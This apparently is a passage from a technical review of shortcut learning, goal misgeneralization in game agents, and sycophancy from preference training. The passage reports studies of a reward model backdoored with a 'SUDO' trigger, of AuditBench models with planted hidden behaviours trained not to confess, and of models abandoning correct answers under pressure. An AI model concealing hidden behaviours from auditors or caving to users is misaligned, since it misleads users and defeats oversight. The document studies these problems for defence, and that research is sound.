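summed over a set of images. A partner that causes the same change at half the strength just passes.

Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners or used an autoencoder with random directions, so the matches are not due to chance. But many features had no partner with the same function. Switching off a feature shows that the network relies on whatever was removed, but the feature's name may fit only one dictionary.

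### A penalty on reliance

SHIFT changes a classifier after it has learned the shortcut. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, instead discourage reliance on the shortcut during training. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. Their method minimises

*R* + λ E[ν²],

where *R* is the ordinary training loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and E[ν²] is the average over training examples of the square of ν, a measure of reliance. One version of ν is

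ν = (∇*s*(*h*) · *v*)(*h* · *v*).

Here *h* is the representation at a chosen layer, *s* is the score that the rest of the network computes from it, and *v* is a unit vector in the direction of the unwanted concept. The first factor is how fast the score changes as the representation moves along *v*, the same quantity that TCAV uses. The second is how far the representation lies along *v*. Their product estimates how much the concept contributes to the score.

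A linear readout shows what the penalty does. Let *s* = *w* · *h* + *c*. The gradient of *s* is then *w* for every input, so ν = (*w* · *v*)(*h* · *v*) and

E[ν²] = (*w* · *v*)² E[(*h* · *v*)²].

The second factor is positive as long as the representation contains anything along *v*, so the penalty is zero exactly when *w* · *v* = 0. Moving the representation a distance *t* along *v* changes the score by *t*(*w* · *v*). The readout is therefore insensitive to the concept under exactly the same condition, though the representation can still encode it.

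In the two-number model of Waterbirds, *h* = (*b*, *g*) for bird and background, *v* = (0, 1) and *s* = *w*₁*b* + *w*₂*g*. Then ν = *w*₂*g*, and because *g* is always +1 or −1, the penalty is λ*w*₂². If every training image has a matching background, then *b* = *g*, the score is (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*b*, and the training loss depends only on the sum of the weights. The three readouts below therefore have the same training loss.

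| *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Score, waterbird on water | Score, waterbird on land | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25λ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | λ |

Only the first labels a waterbird on land correctly, and it is the only one with no penalty. Fel and colleagues prove this more generally for linear readouts on a fixed representation. If some readout minimises the training loss without using the concept, any positive λ selects such a readout.

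They also tried other measures of reliance. One uses the gradient factor alone, and another replaces the representation's position along *v* with another image's and records how much the score changes. These penalties differ only by a constant factor when the readout is linear, but they can behave differently when it is nonlinear, because a gradient describes only small changes near the training examples.

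### Waterbirds without exceptions

To test the penalty, Fel and colleagues made a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training images in which the background always matched the bird. They fine-tuned all of DINOv2, the vision transformer trained without labels. The test set contained 256 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6 per cent with ordinary training and between 93 and 97.7 per cent with the different penalties.

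The training labels could not have produced this improvement, so the extra information came from the direction *v*. The researchers computed *v* as a difference of means from 64 other birds, each shown once on water and once on land. This required no bird labels, only pairs in which nothing but the background changed. Such pairs are easy to make by pasting birds onto backgrounds, but much harder to find for most real shortcuts.

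The result also depends on what DINOv2 learned during pretraining. A penalty can stop a network from using the background, but the features that identify the bird have to come from elsewhere. Izmailov and colleagues' warning that pretrained networks may already recognise the Waterbirds species applies here too.

When the researchers froze DINOv2 and trained only a readout, every penalty brought worst-group accuracy above 94 per cent, close to the result of balanced training. Deleting the background direction from the representation worked about as well. However, the original background detector fell almost to chance after deletion, whereas it worked as well as before under the penalties. This is the main advantage of a penalty for someone who wants to keep monitoring a concept while preventing its use.

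The advantage is less certain when the whole network can change. Training can reduce either of the two factors in ν, by making the readout stop responding to the background or by making the earlier layers stop representing it along *v*. The representations of land and water pictures of the same kind of bird gradually merged when ν included both factors, but stayed apart when it used the gradient alone. Both versions made the network rely much less on the background, but only the network trained with the gradient alone continued to encode it clearly. When the penalty was applied at an intermediate layer, worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.9 per cent for the two-factor version to 93.8 per cent for the one that swaps positions between images, and the original detector kept working in every case.

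Merging a concept is different from failing to detect it. A network may still be able to use a concept after a linear probe stops finding it, so the probe's result does not prove that a correction has removed the concept. Accuracy on birds with unusual backgrounds is better evidence because it measures the behaviour the correction was meant to change.

The penalty can also apply to only some images. In an experiment with pictures of English springers, a breed of spaniel, Fel and colleagues wanted a classifier to rely on the dog's tongue when it was visible and otherwise on its ears. They used features from a sparse autoencoder to identify both the condition and the body parts, and penalised reliance on a part only in images where the condition held. Maps of the classifier's evidence matched the rule, and covering parts of the pictures confirmed that its score depended on them as intended.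 The researchers have also applied the penalty to sycophancy in language models.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

The choice of direction affected the results much more than the choice of penalty. Fel and colleagues froze DINOv2 and compared a difference-of-means direction with the weights of a linear probe fitted to the same balanced images. Worst-group accuracy was about 90 per cent with the difference of means and about 80 per cent with the probe, even though a probe is designed to detect the concept as accurately as possible.

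For example, suppose a representation consists of two numbers, (*g* + *k*, *k*), where *g* is +1 for water and −1 for land, and *k* is the brightness of the picture, which is unrelated to the background. Subtracting the second number from the first gives *g* exactly, so a perfect probe has the direction (1, −1). But changing the background from land to water changes only the first number, so the difference of means is along (1, 0).

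A readout that adds the two numbers has the score *g* + 2*k*, which depends on the background. Its weights are (1, 1), and their product with the probe's direction is 1 − 1 = 0, so a penalty along that direction does not detect this dependence. Their product with the difference of means is 1, so a penalty along that direction works. The probe includes the second number only to cancel out the brightness. That improves detection, but it turns the probe away from the direction in which the representation moves when the background changes.

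If Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation and *v* is the direction in which the concept moves it, the best linear detector is proportional to Σ⁻¹*v*. This detector is guaranteed to point along *v* only if the representation varies equally in all directions. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder's encoder detects a feature, and its decoder holds the direction that the feature adds to the representation. SHIFT subtracts the decoder's direction, which is the right one for an intervention.

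Fel and colleagues also tested directions between the two and beyond. For any direction, let *r*² be the squared correlation between an image's position along it and the presence of the concept, and let *V* be the variance of the representation along it. They looked for the directions that maximise

*r*² · *V*^γ

for different values of γ. At γ = 0 only detection counts, and the result is a least-squares probe. At γ = 1 it is the difference of means, and for very large γ it is simply the direction in which the representation varies most. Worst-group accuracy was just over 60 per cent at γ = 0, levelled off at its highest values between 1 and 2, and then declined. The difference of means is therefore close to the best choice in this family.

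A difference of means from the standard Waterbirds training set would be a poor choice of direction, because it mixes the background with the kind of bird. A penalty along that direction would discourage the network from using the core feature, the kind of bird, as well as the background.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Medical images are a harder test because researchers can't paste a disease onto a new background. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, which is plainly visible on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and may then miss the untreated patients who need help most.

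Fel and colleagues selected 1,152 training images from the 224,316 chest X-rays in CheXpert. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither. The test set had 25 patients for each combination of lung condition and drain status. They froze RAD-DINO, an image network for radiology, and trained a linear readout on its representation. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent for the same readout trained on balanced data. A penalty along the drain direction, computed from 600 other X-rays with drain labels, closed most of this gap.

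The researchers then had an AI agent look for the shortcut. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes of training images. The agent, based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5, described what each feature highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10. One version rated how likely a feature was to mark a tube, drain or line, and the other rated how likely it was to be a misleading cue of any kind. Neither saw any drain labels. The first gave 24 features a score of at least 8, and the second gave 38, including some for electrode leads, printed text and image borders.

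To turn these features into directions, the researchers ranked the 600 X-rays by how strongly the selected features responded to them. Within each class, they treated the top 40 per cent as images with the shortcut and the bottom 40 per cent as images without it, and discarded the rest. They paired the two sets and computed the difference between their means. They also added the directions in which the differences between pairs varied most, usually for a total of eight directions. With penalties along these directions, the readout matched the one trained on balanced data, and in several cases outperformed it.

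One likely reason is that drains differ in side, position and angle, so a single direction can't describe them all. The extra directions may also have captured other misleading cues. The agent doesn't account for all of the improvement, because eight directions also worked better than one when the researchers used the drain labels.

The agent had indirect help from the researchers' knowledge of drains. It had no drain labels, but the researchers used such labels to balance the 600 X-rays that it helped to rank, and to choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The instructions for the general agent also mentioned medical equipment. A hospital that had never suspected drains would have none of this help.

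The test set is also small. With 25 patients in each group, 56.0 per cent is 14 correct answers and 33.3 per cent is about 8, so the gap between the uncorrected and balanced readouts is about six patients. Even the balanced readout was barely better than guessing in its worst group. The penalty can remove errors caused by the drain, but it can't supply evidence of a collapsed lung that a linear readout can't get from the frozen network.

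## Proxy goals in game-playing agents

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can pursue it skilfully over many moves, whereas a classifier that relies on chest drains makes one wrong prediction at a time. The simplest examples of such agents come from video games, where researchers train them by reinforcement learning. A network called the policy receives an image of the game and chooses an action, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely.

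Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to encourage, even though the reward is correct. These agents score badly on their reward once conditions change, unlike the pinball network that nudged the table, which scored very well on its reward. Their proxy goals are therefore more like the backgrounds in Waterbirds than like the biased decisions behind the hiring tool.

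"Pursue" describes only behaviour here. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a model if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not the network represents that goal internally. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert bot that did so. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties, which were part of the agent's input.

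### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

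The agent often hits the coin by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1 per cent of them. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5 per cent, and the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues used another baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have had a weak influence on its behaviour.

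Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. In Waterbirds, exceptions in 5 per cent of the training pictures were not enough, possibly because a network can memorise 240 pictures more easily than about 2,000 game levels.

The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than just going right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. The critic, a second output that predicts future reward and guides the policy's training, had a different proxy. Its predictions were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images, whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic share their convolutional layers, so the same representations supported two different proxies.

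Attribution maps for the critic were less informative. They highlighted the end wall and occasionally the coin, but did not show whether the coin affected the critic's predictions. Comparing predictions with and without a coin made this clearer.

### Corners, colours and shapes

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They trained other agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents were at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but the agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

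A proxy can also be a useful step towards the real goal. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Another maze experiment resembles the tests of shape and texture. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

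Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found a more mundane cause. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem, which would look like a preference for shape. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. The agents differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights and training mazes, so chance alone can determine which proxy an agent learns.

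The result also depends on the objects. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, and found that shape usually influenced their later choices more than colour did. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. To check whether its choices were consistent, they gave each object a score such that

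P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)).

If A scores one point higher than the other object, for example, the agent chooses A 73 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although training had never required them to rank objects.

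Most of these agents were trained first on one goal and then on another, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. If both goals had the same shape, for instance, the agent came to value that shape more and the second goal's colour less than it otherwise would have. Hermann and Lampinen saw something similar in image networks, where an easy feature could suppress a harder one that was equally useful.

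### Inside a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the activations of one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. The agent's network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It was trained in mazes with the cheese placed at random within the top-right five-by-five area.

They first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate, at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so it did not ignore the cheese. They then predicted the outcome from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when these distances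 were longer. Predictions using all three were 82.4 per cent accurate, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese.

Accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without the distance from the cheese to the corner. Leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one point. The agent therefore went for the cheese mainly when the cheese was close to where it had been in training. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the maze. In some mazes the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner, so those two goals don't explain all of its behaviour.

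To find what the network encoded about the cheese, the researchers looked at a layer about halfway through. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that forms a coarse map of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. They moved the cheese around and inspected the maps by eye. In 11 channels, the positive activations moved with the cheese.

They tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The channels evidently carry the position of the cheese and a little other information. In a separate comparison,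 replacing 11 randomly chosen channels had about the same small effect wherever the cheese was.

The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation in one of the 11 channels to a large positive value. The agent then often walked to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near its usual route to the corner.

They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step. A path whose three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 scores the cube root of 0.216, or 0.6. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. Because the score is an average per step, a ten-step path scoring 0.647 would be completed only about 1 per cent of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways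 of tracking it.

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. They computed a "top-right vector" from a pair of mazes with and without a path to the extreme top-right corner. Adding it made the agent more likely to go there. Applying both changes together produced both effects, which supports the idea that the corner and the cheese influence the agent separately. But adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner.

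### Tracking the cheese and going for it

The maze network resembles the image classifiers that encode shape but classify by texture, because its channels encode the cheese's location even in places where the agent tends to ignore the cheese. But the agent does rely on the cheese in some mazes, whereas such a classifier gives shape little weight in general. The maze experiments also provide stronger evidence than a probe would, because changing the activations changed the agent's route.

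Moving the coin or the cheese is the most direct test of what goal an agent pursues. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) infers intention by checking whether an agent adapts its behaviour when the coin moves. An agent trained with coins in varied places adapts, while the original CoinRun agent does not. But an agent might walk past the cheese because its network fails to detect it, or because the network detects it but gives it too little influence on the agent's actions. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but Mini and colleagues' work points to the second for the agent they studied.

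It is less clear that they found a goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was in the same place. This suggests that the vector represents the cheese's location, and editing that representation is much like moving the cheese in the picture. The 11 channels don't explain how the network chooses between the cheese and the corner.

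Mini and colleagues also didn't test whether internal analysis can reveal an unknown proxy. They chose this network because it was known to misgeneralize, and they knew where the cheese had been in training. They found the channels by moving the cheese, which they already suspected was important. Their best predictions of the agent's choices came from distances in the maze and used no activations.

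The findings extend to similar networks. Turner, who supervised the study, tried the cheese vector on the other maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, and it worked on essentially all those that ever went out of their way for cheese. It didn't work on the agent trained with cheese always in the exact corner square, which never made a detour for cheese and so had no cheese-seeking to remove.

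### Training on levels that separate the goals

Researchers can train agents on levels where the proxy and the real goal conflict, if they can generate such levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many of these levels an agent needs. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may never correct this behaviour.

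Their alternative uses regret, which for each level is

regret = best possible score − the agent's score.

The agent trains on levels that an adversary selects for high regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the cheese is away from the corner. Unlike group DRO, this method needs no advance knowledge of the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its score is within that margin of the best possible on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

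In practice, the adversary has to find the levels and estimate their regret. The researchers tested three maze games. With standard training, agents pursued the proxy until the share of levels that separated it from the goal reached about 10 per cent in two games and about 1 per cent in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent, and some succeeded at lower shares. The strongest version worked in all three games at every non-zero share tested, but it required calculating the best possible score exactly, which is rarely possible outside simple games.

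Without that calculation, the researchers used the highest score an agent had ever achieved on a level as an estimate of the best possible score. With this estimate, training with the most flexible adversary did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance on the levels that mattered, so the estimated regret on those levels was too low.

These methods need at least some levels that separate the goals, or a way to create them. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without rewards from such levels. Their company's algorithm compared unrewarded images from the new levels with the training data and proposed two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person chose the coin, and after further training the agent got it in 71.7 per cent of levels, 16 percentage points above the crude program. Outsiders cannot easily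 check how the algorithm arrived at the two goals, because it is proprietary.

Regret-based training also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels where the goals conflict. This is easy to ensure in CoinRun, which rewards the agent only for touching the coin, wherever the coin is.

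## Sycophancy and other proxies learned from preference data

No program can check whether a reply is helpful the way one can check whether a CoinRun agent has touched the coin. Developers of language models therefore often train on preference data, which are pairs of replies to the same prompt with one marked as better. A model can learn a proxy from these data because the replies marked as better also tend to share some other property, such as length.

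### Learning from comparisons

A reward model scores each reply. Developers usually make one by replacing a language model's output layer. The formula that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices, 1 / (1 + e^(−difference in score)), then gives the probability that one reply is preferred to another. A reply that scores two points more than its rival should be preferred 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model then learns to produce replies that score highly.

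Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the language model as a reference and uses

β ln(current probability of the reply / its probability under the frozen copy)

as the reply's score in the formula above, where β is a constant. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one. The scores are ln 2 and −ln 2, and the formula gives the chosen reply an 80 per cent chance of winning. Only the difference matters, so the chosen reply can even become less probable if the rejected one falls further.

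Neither method receives information about why a reply won. Suppose that in every training pair the chosen reply is one unit more accurate than the rejected one and also one unit longer. A reward model that gives two points per unit of accuracy predicts every choice with 88 per cent confidence, and so does one that gives two points per unit of length. The data cannot distinguish these two models, just as a Waterbirds training set without exceptions cannot distinguish a model that relies on the bird from one that relies on the background. A confident tone, tidy formatting or agreement with the user could replace length in this example.

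The labels may also be at fault when a model learns to agree with users. People and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply, according to research by Sharma and others cited in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) describes how a reward model can then learn a general rule that agreement is good, and how training the language model to score highly strengthens that rule. The paper proposes constraining training so that agreement with the user's stance does not increase, while otherwise keeping the result as close as possible to that of ordinary training.

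### Features inside reward models

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined four reward models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers took pairs that a model ranked correctly and altered them in ways that should not affect which reply is better:

- In paraphrasing, GPT-4o reworded the parts of each reply with the most influence on its score, and repeated this until the ranking reversed.
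- In pattern injection, the researchers added a warning that the better reply might be harmful and a sentence calling the worse reply helpful and safe.
- The backdoor test used a model with poisoned training data, in which the word "SUDO" in the prompt reversed the ranking.

To detect the alterations, they used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the layer 12 activations into features, averaged each feature over the reply, and took the absolute difference between the two replies' averages. They then trained a small classifier on these differences to tell altered pairs from original ones. On a dataset about harmless replies, it identified paraphrased pairs with 92 to 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 51 to 56 per cent for a classifier that used the raw activations.

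Some of this gap may come from the averaging, which can cancel out a signal in raw activations that an autoencoder feature would preserve. The classifier may also have recognised GPT-4o's style or the added phrases, whether or not the reward model relied on them. Changing the activations is therefore a better test of what the reward model relies on.

The researchers tried two corrections. Feature steering suppresses the autoencoder features that the alterations activate most. Residual correction keeps the reward model unchanged and adds a second score, computed from all the features. They trained this score to restore the right ranking on altered pairs and stay near zero on original ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smallest model after pattern injection. The first row starts with 0 and 100 because the researchers kept only pairs that the model ranked correctly before the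 alteration and incorrectly after it.

| Correction | Altered pairs | Original pairs | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 83.0 |
| Steering with raw activations | 40.8 | 47.6 | 16.9 |
| Steering with autoencoder features | 60.5 | 74.8 | 57.9 |
| Residual correction | 95.2 | 93.9 | 82.6 |

Residual correction looks best here, but it only offsets the effect of the original reliance on the final score and doesn't remove the reliance itself. It was also much less effective against paraphrases, restoring only 33.3 per cent of this model's rankings. Steering gives more direct evidence of reliance. In the poisoned model, suppressing a set of features restored 95.1 per cent of the rankings that the trigger word had reversed.

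Steering with autoencoder features greatly reduced the smallest model's accuracy on other tasks, but the drop was almost the same for paraphrases and added phrases. Much of the drop may therefore come from replacing the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction.

Autoencoder features can also help find the training pairs that matter. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs concerned with safety. For each feature, they added up its activations over the chosen replies (*h*⁺) and over the rejected replies (*h*⁻), and computed

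(*h*⁺ − *h*⁻) / (*h*⁺ + *h*⁻ + *C*),

where *C* is the average of *h*⁺ + *h*⁻ over all features. The constant keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating. They used these to score every training pair, reversed the labels of the pairs that most strongly favoured safe replies, and trained new reward models. The table gives the smaller model's scores on a standard benchmark.

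| Labels reversed | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5%, by difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5%, by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing 0.5 per cent of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered the safety score to 83.1. The features evidently identified pairs with a large and specific effect. Using the features to improve the data had a much smaller effect. Removing the 4 per cent of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised the smaller model's safety score to 94.2 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5, and removing more did not help further.

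The feature names may be inaccurate. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as marking content that engages in or promotes harm, yet this feature was more active in the chosen replies. Refusals often mention the harm in question, so the feature may respond to harm as a topic rather than to unsafe behaviour.

### Searching a model for a hidden behaviour

An auditor of a finished language model has to find out how the model behaves, often without knowing what to look for. Marks and others (2025) studied this problem with a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built on their methods in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users, flattering them or secretly favouring a country.

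The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best additional tool used another model to write varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, and raised success to 58.0 per cent without access to activations. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models trained on conversations, where success stayed at about 34 per cent. Sparse autoencoders helped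 little with any kind of model, and steering the models towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3 per cent.

These results depend on the agent as well as the tools. Some tools produced relevant evidence, but the agent used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis. Cardozo and colleagues found a similar problem with image classifiers, where explanations contained information about shortcuts but people could not see it.

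Flattery was also easier to find than deference to users. The agent reliably identified flattery through ordinary chat, but identified deference in only 17 of 64 audits. With summaries of longer, automatically generated conversations, that number rose to 41. Flattery appears in many of a model's replies, whereas deference may appear only after a user pushes back.

Planted behaviours may not resemble ones that arise in normal training. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the method of planting a behaviour affects whether interpretability tools can recover it. Across 19 models with harmless planted quirks, the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, recovered the quirk better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Poor recovery may therefore partly reflect damage from the planting.

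### How OLMo 3 became more sycophantic

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophantic agreement that nobody had deliberately trained into OLMo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers can follow a behaviour through OLMo 3's training because the institute published the training data and intermediate versions of the models.

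They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly and challenged each answer. The eleven challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model acknowledge its mistake. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example replies, the model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time. After DPO it switched 32 per cent of the time, and the rate stayed about the same through the last stage of training.

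The preference data contained almost no examples resembling this behaviour. Only 4 per cent of the examples had more than one turn. A text search found 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, and none showed a model abandoning a right answer. When Fel and colleagues had a language model judge the replies, it marked fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs as sycophantic, and it flagged rejected replies more often than chosen ones.

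The labels did not favour agreement in general either. Blank and colleagues found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9 per cent of chosen replies and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a premise, that reply was chosen 10.6 per cent of the time if the premise was false and 87.3 per cent if it was true. The mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe therefore cannot easily explain the increase here, although it may operate in other data.

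Blank and colleagues trace the increase to how the institute made the pairs. In about half of them, a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen reply and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The method assumes that a model can learn from the difference in quality even if neither reply is especially good. But the strong model also gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the weak one.

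If the author of a reply determines its label, the score that best explains the labels is

ln(probability under the strong model / probability under the weak model).

This score is high for anything the strong model is much more likely to write than the weak one. For giving in to a challenge, it is about ln 22.5, or 3.1. The training prompts rarely include such a challenge, but training on them makes the model write more like the strong model and less like the weak one on every subject. According to this explanation, the model therefore also becomes more likely to give in when challenged.

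Reversing the labels while keeping the same prompts and replies tests the explanation. With the original labels, training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent. With the weak model's replies as the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6 per cent, compared with 12 per cent before DPO.

The researchers also trained 15 models with different pairs of authors. The logarithm of the ratio between the authors' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the resulting models' rates. This is weaker evidence that sycophancy specifically was the cause, because larger and more capable authors also tended to be more sycophantic. The ratio may partly reflect a difference in ability, and reversing the labels doesn't separate the two because it reverses both differences. Authors of equal ability with different sycophancy rates would provide a cleaner test.

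The contrast between chosen and rejected replies matters. When Blank and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the chosen replies, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did with DPO. Six other methods that compare chosen and rejected replies raised it at least as much as DPO did. A different model, Tülu 3, became slightly less sycophantic during its original DPO training, which used replies from a larger pool of models. When the researchers replaced those replies with ones from the same strong and weak models, its sycophancy more than doubled.

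### The dispute over preference training

Yang and colleagues argue that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They measured sycophancy in three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, at every major stage of training, using three benchmarks. SycEval challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. The Perez benchmark tests whether a model adopts a user's stated opinions. ELEPHANT tests whether a model flatters or excuses people who ask for advice. The table gives scores in per cent before and after preference training.

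| Benchmark | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 | 53.4 → 48.0 |
| Perez | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 |
| ELEPHANT | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 | 76.6 → 74.2 |

Scores rose in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every comparison, the model's score before preference training was at least 92 per cent of its score afterwards. The equivalent figure for OLMo 3 in the experiment by Blank and colleagues is 38 per cent.

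The measurements differ in ways that could explain much of this. SycEval is the closest to Blank and colleagues' test, but its challenges escalate to detailed justifications and citations. A model that already gives in about 60 per cent of the time under such pressure has less room to get worse than one that gives in to short challenges 12 per cent of the time. The 92 per cent figure also depends on where the scale starts. A neutral model would score 50 on the Perez benchmark, and before preference training Tülu 3 already had 83 per cent of the excess over 50 that it had afterwards.

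The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. All three scores for OLMo 3 rose during DPO. Both studies also found that Tülu 3 became less likely to give in to challenges at that stage. Together they suggest that a model can acquire a good deal of sycophancy before preference training, and that particular preference data can greatly increase one form of it.

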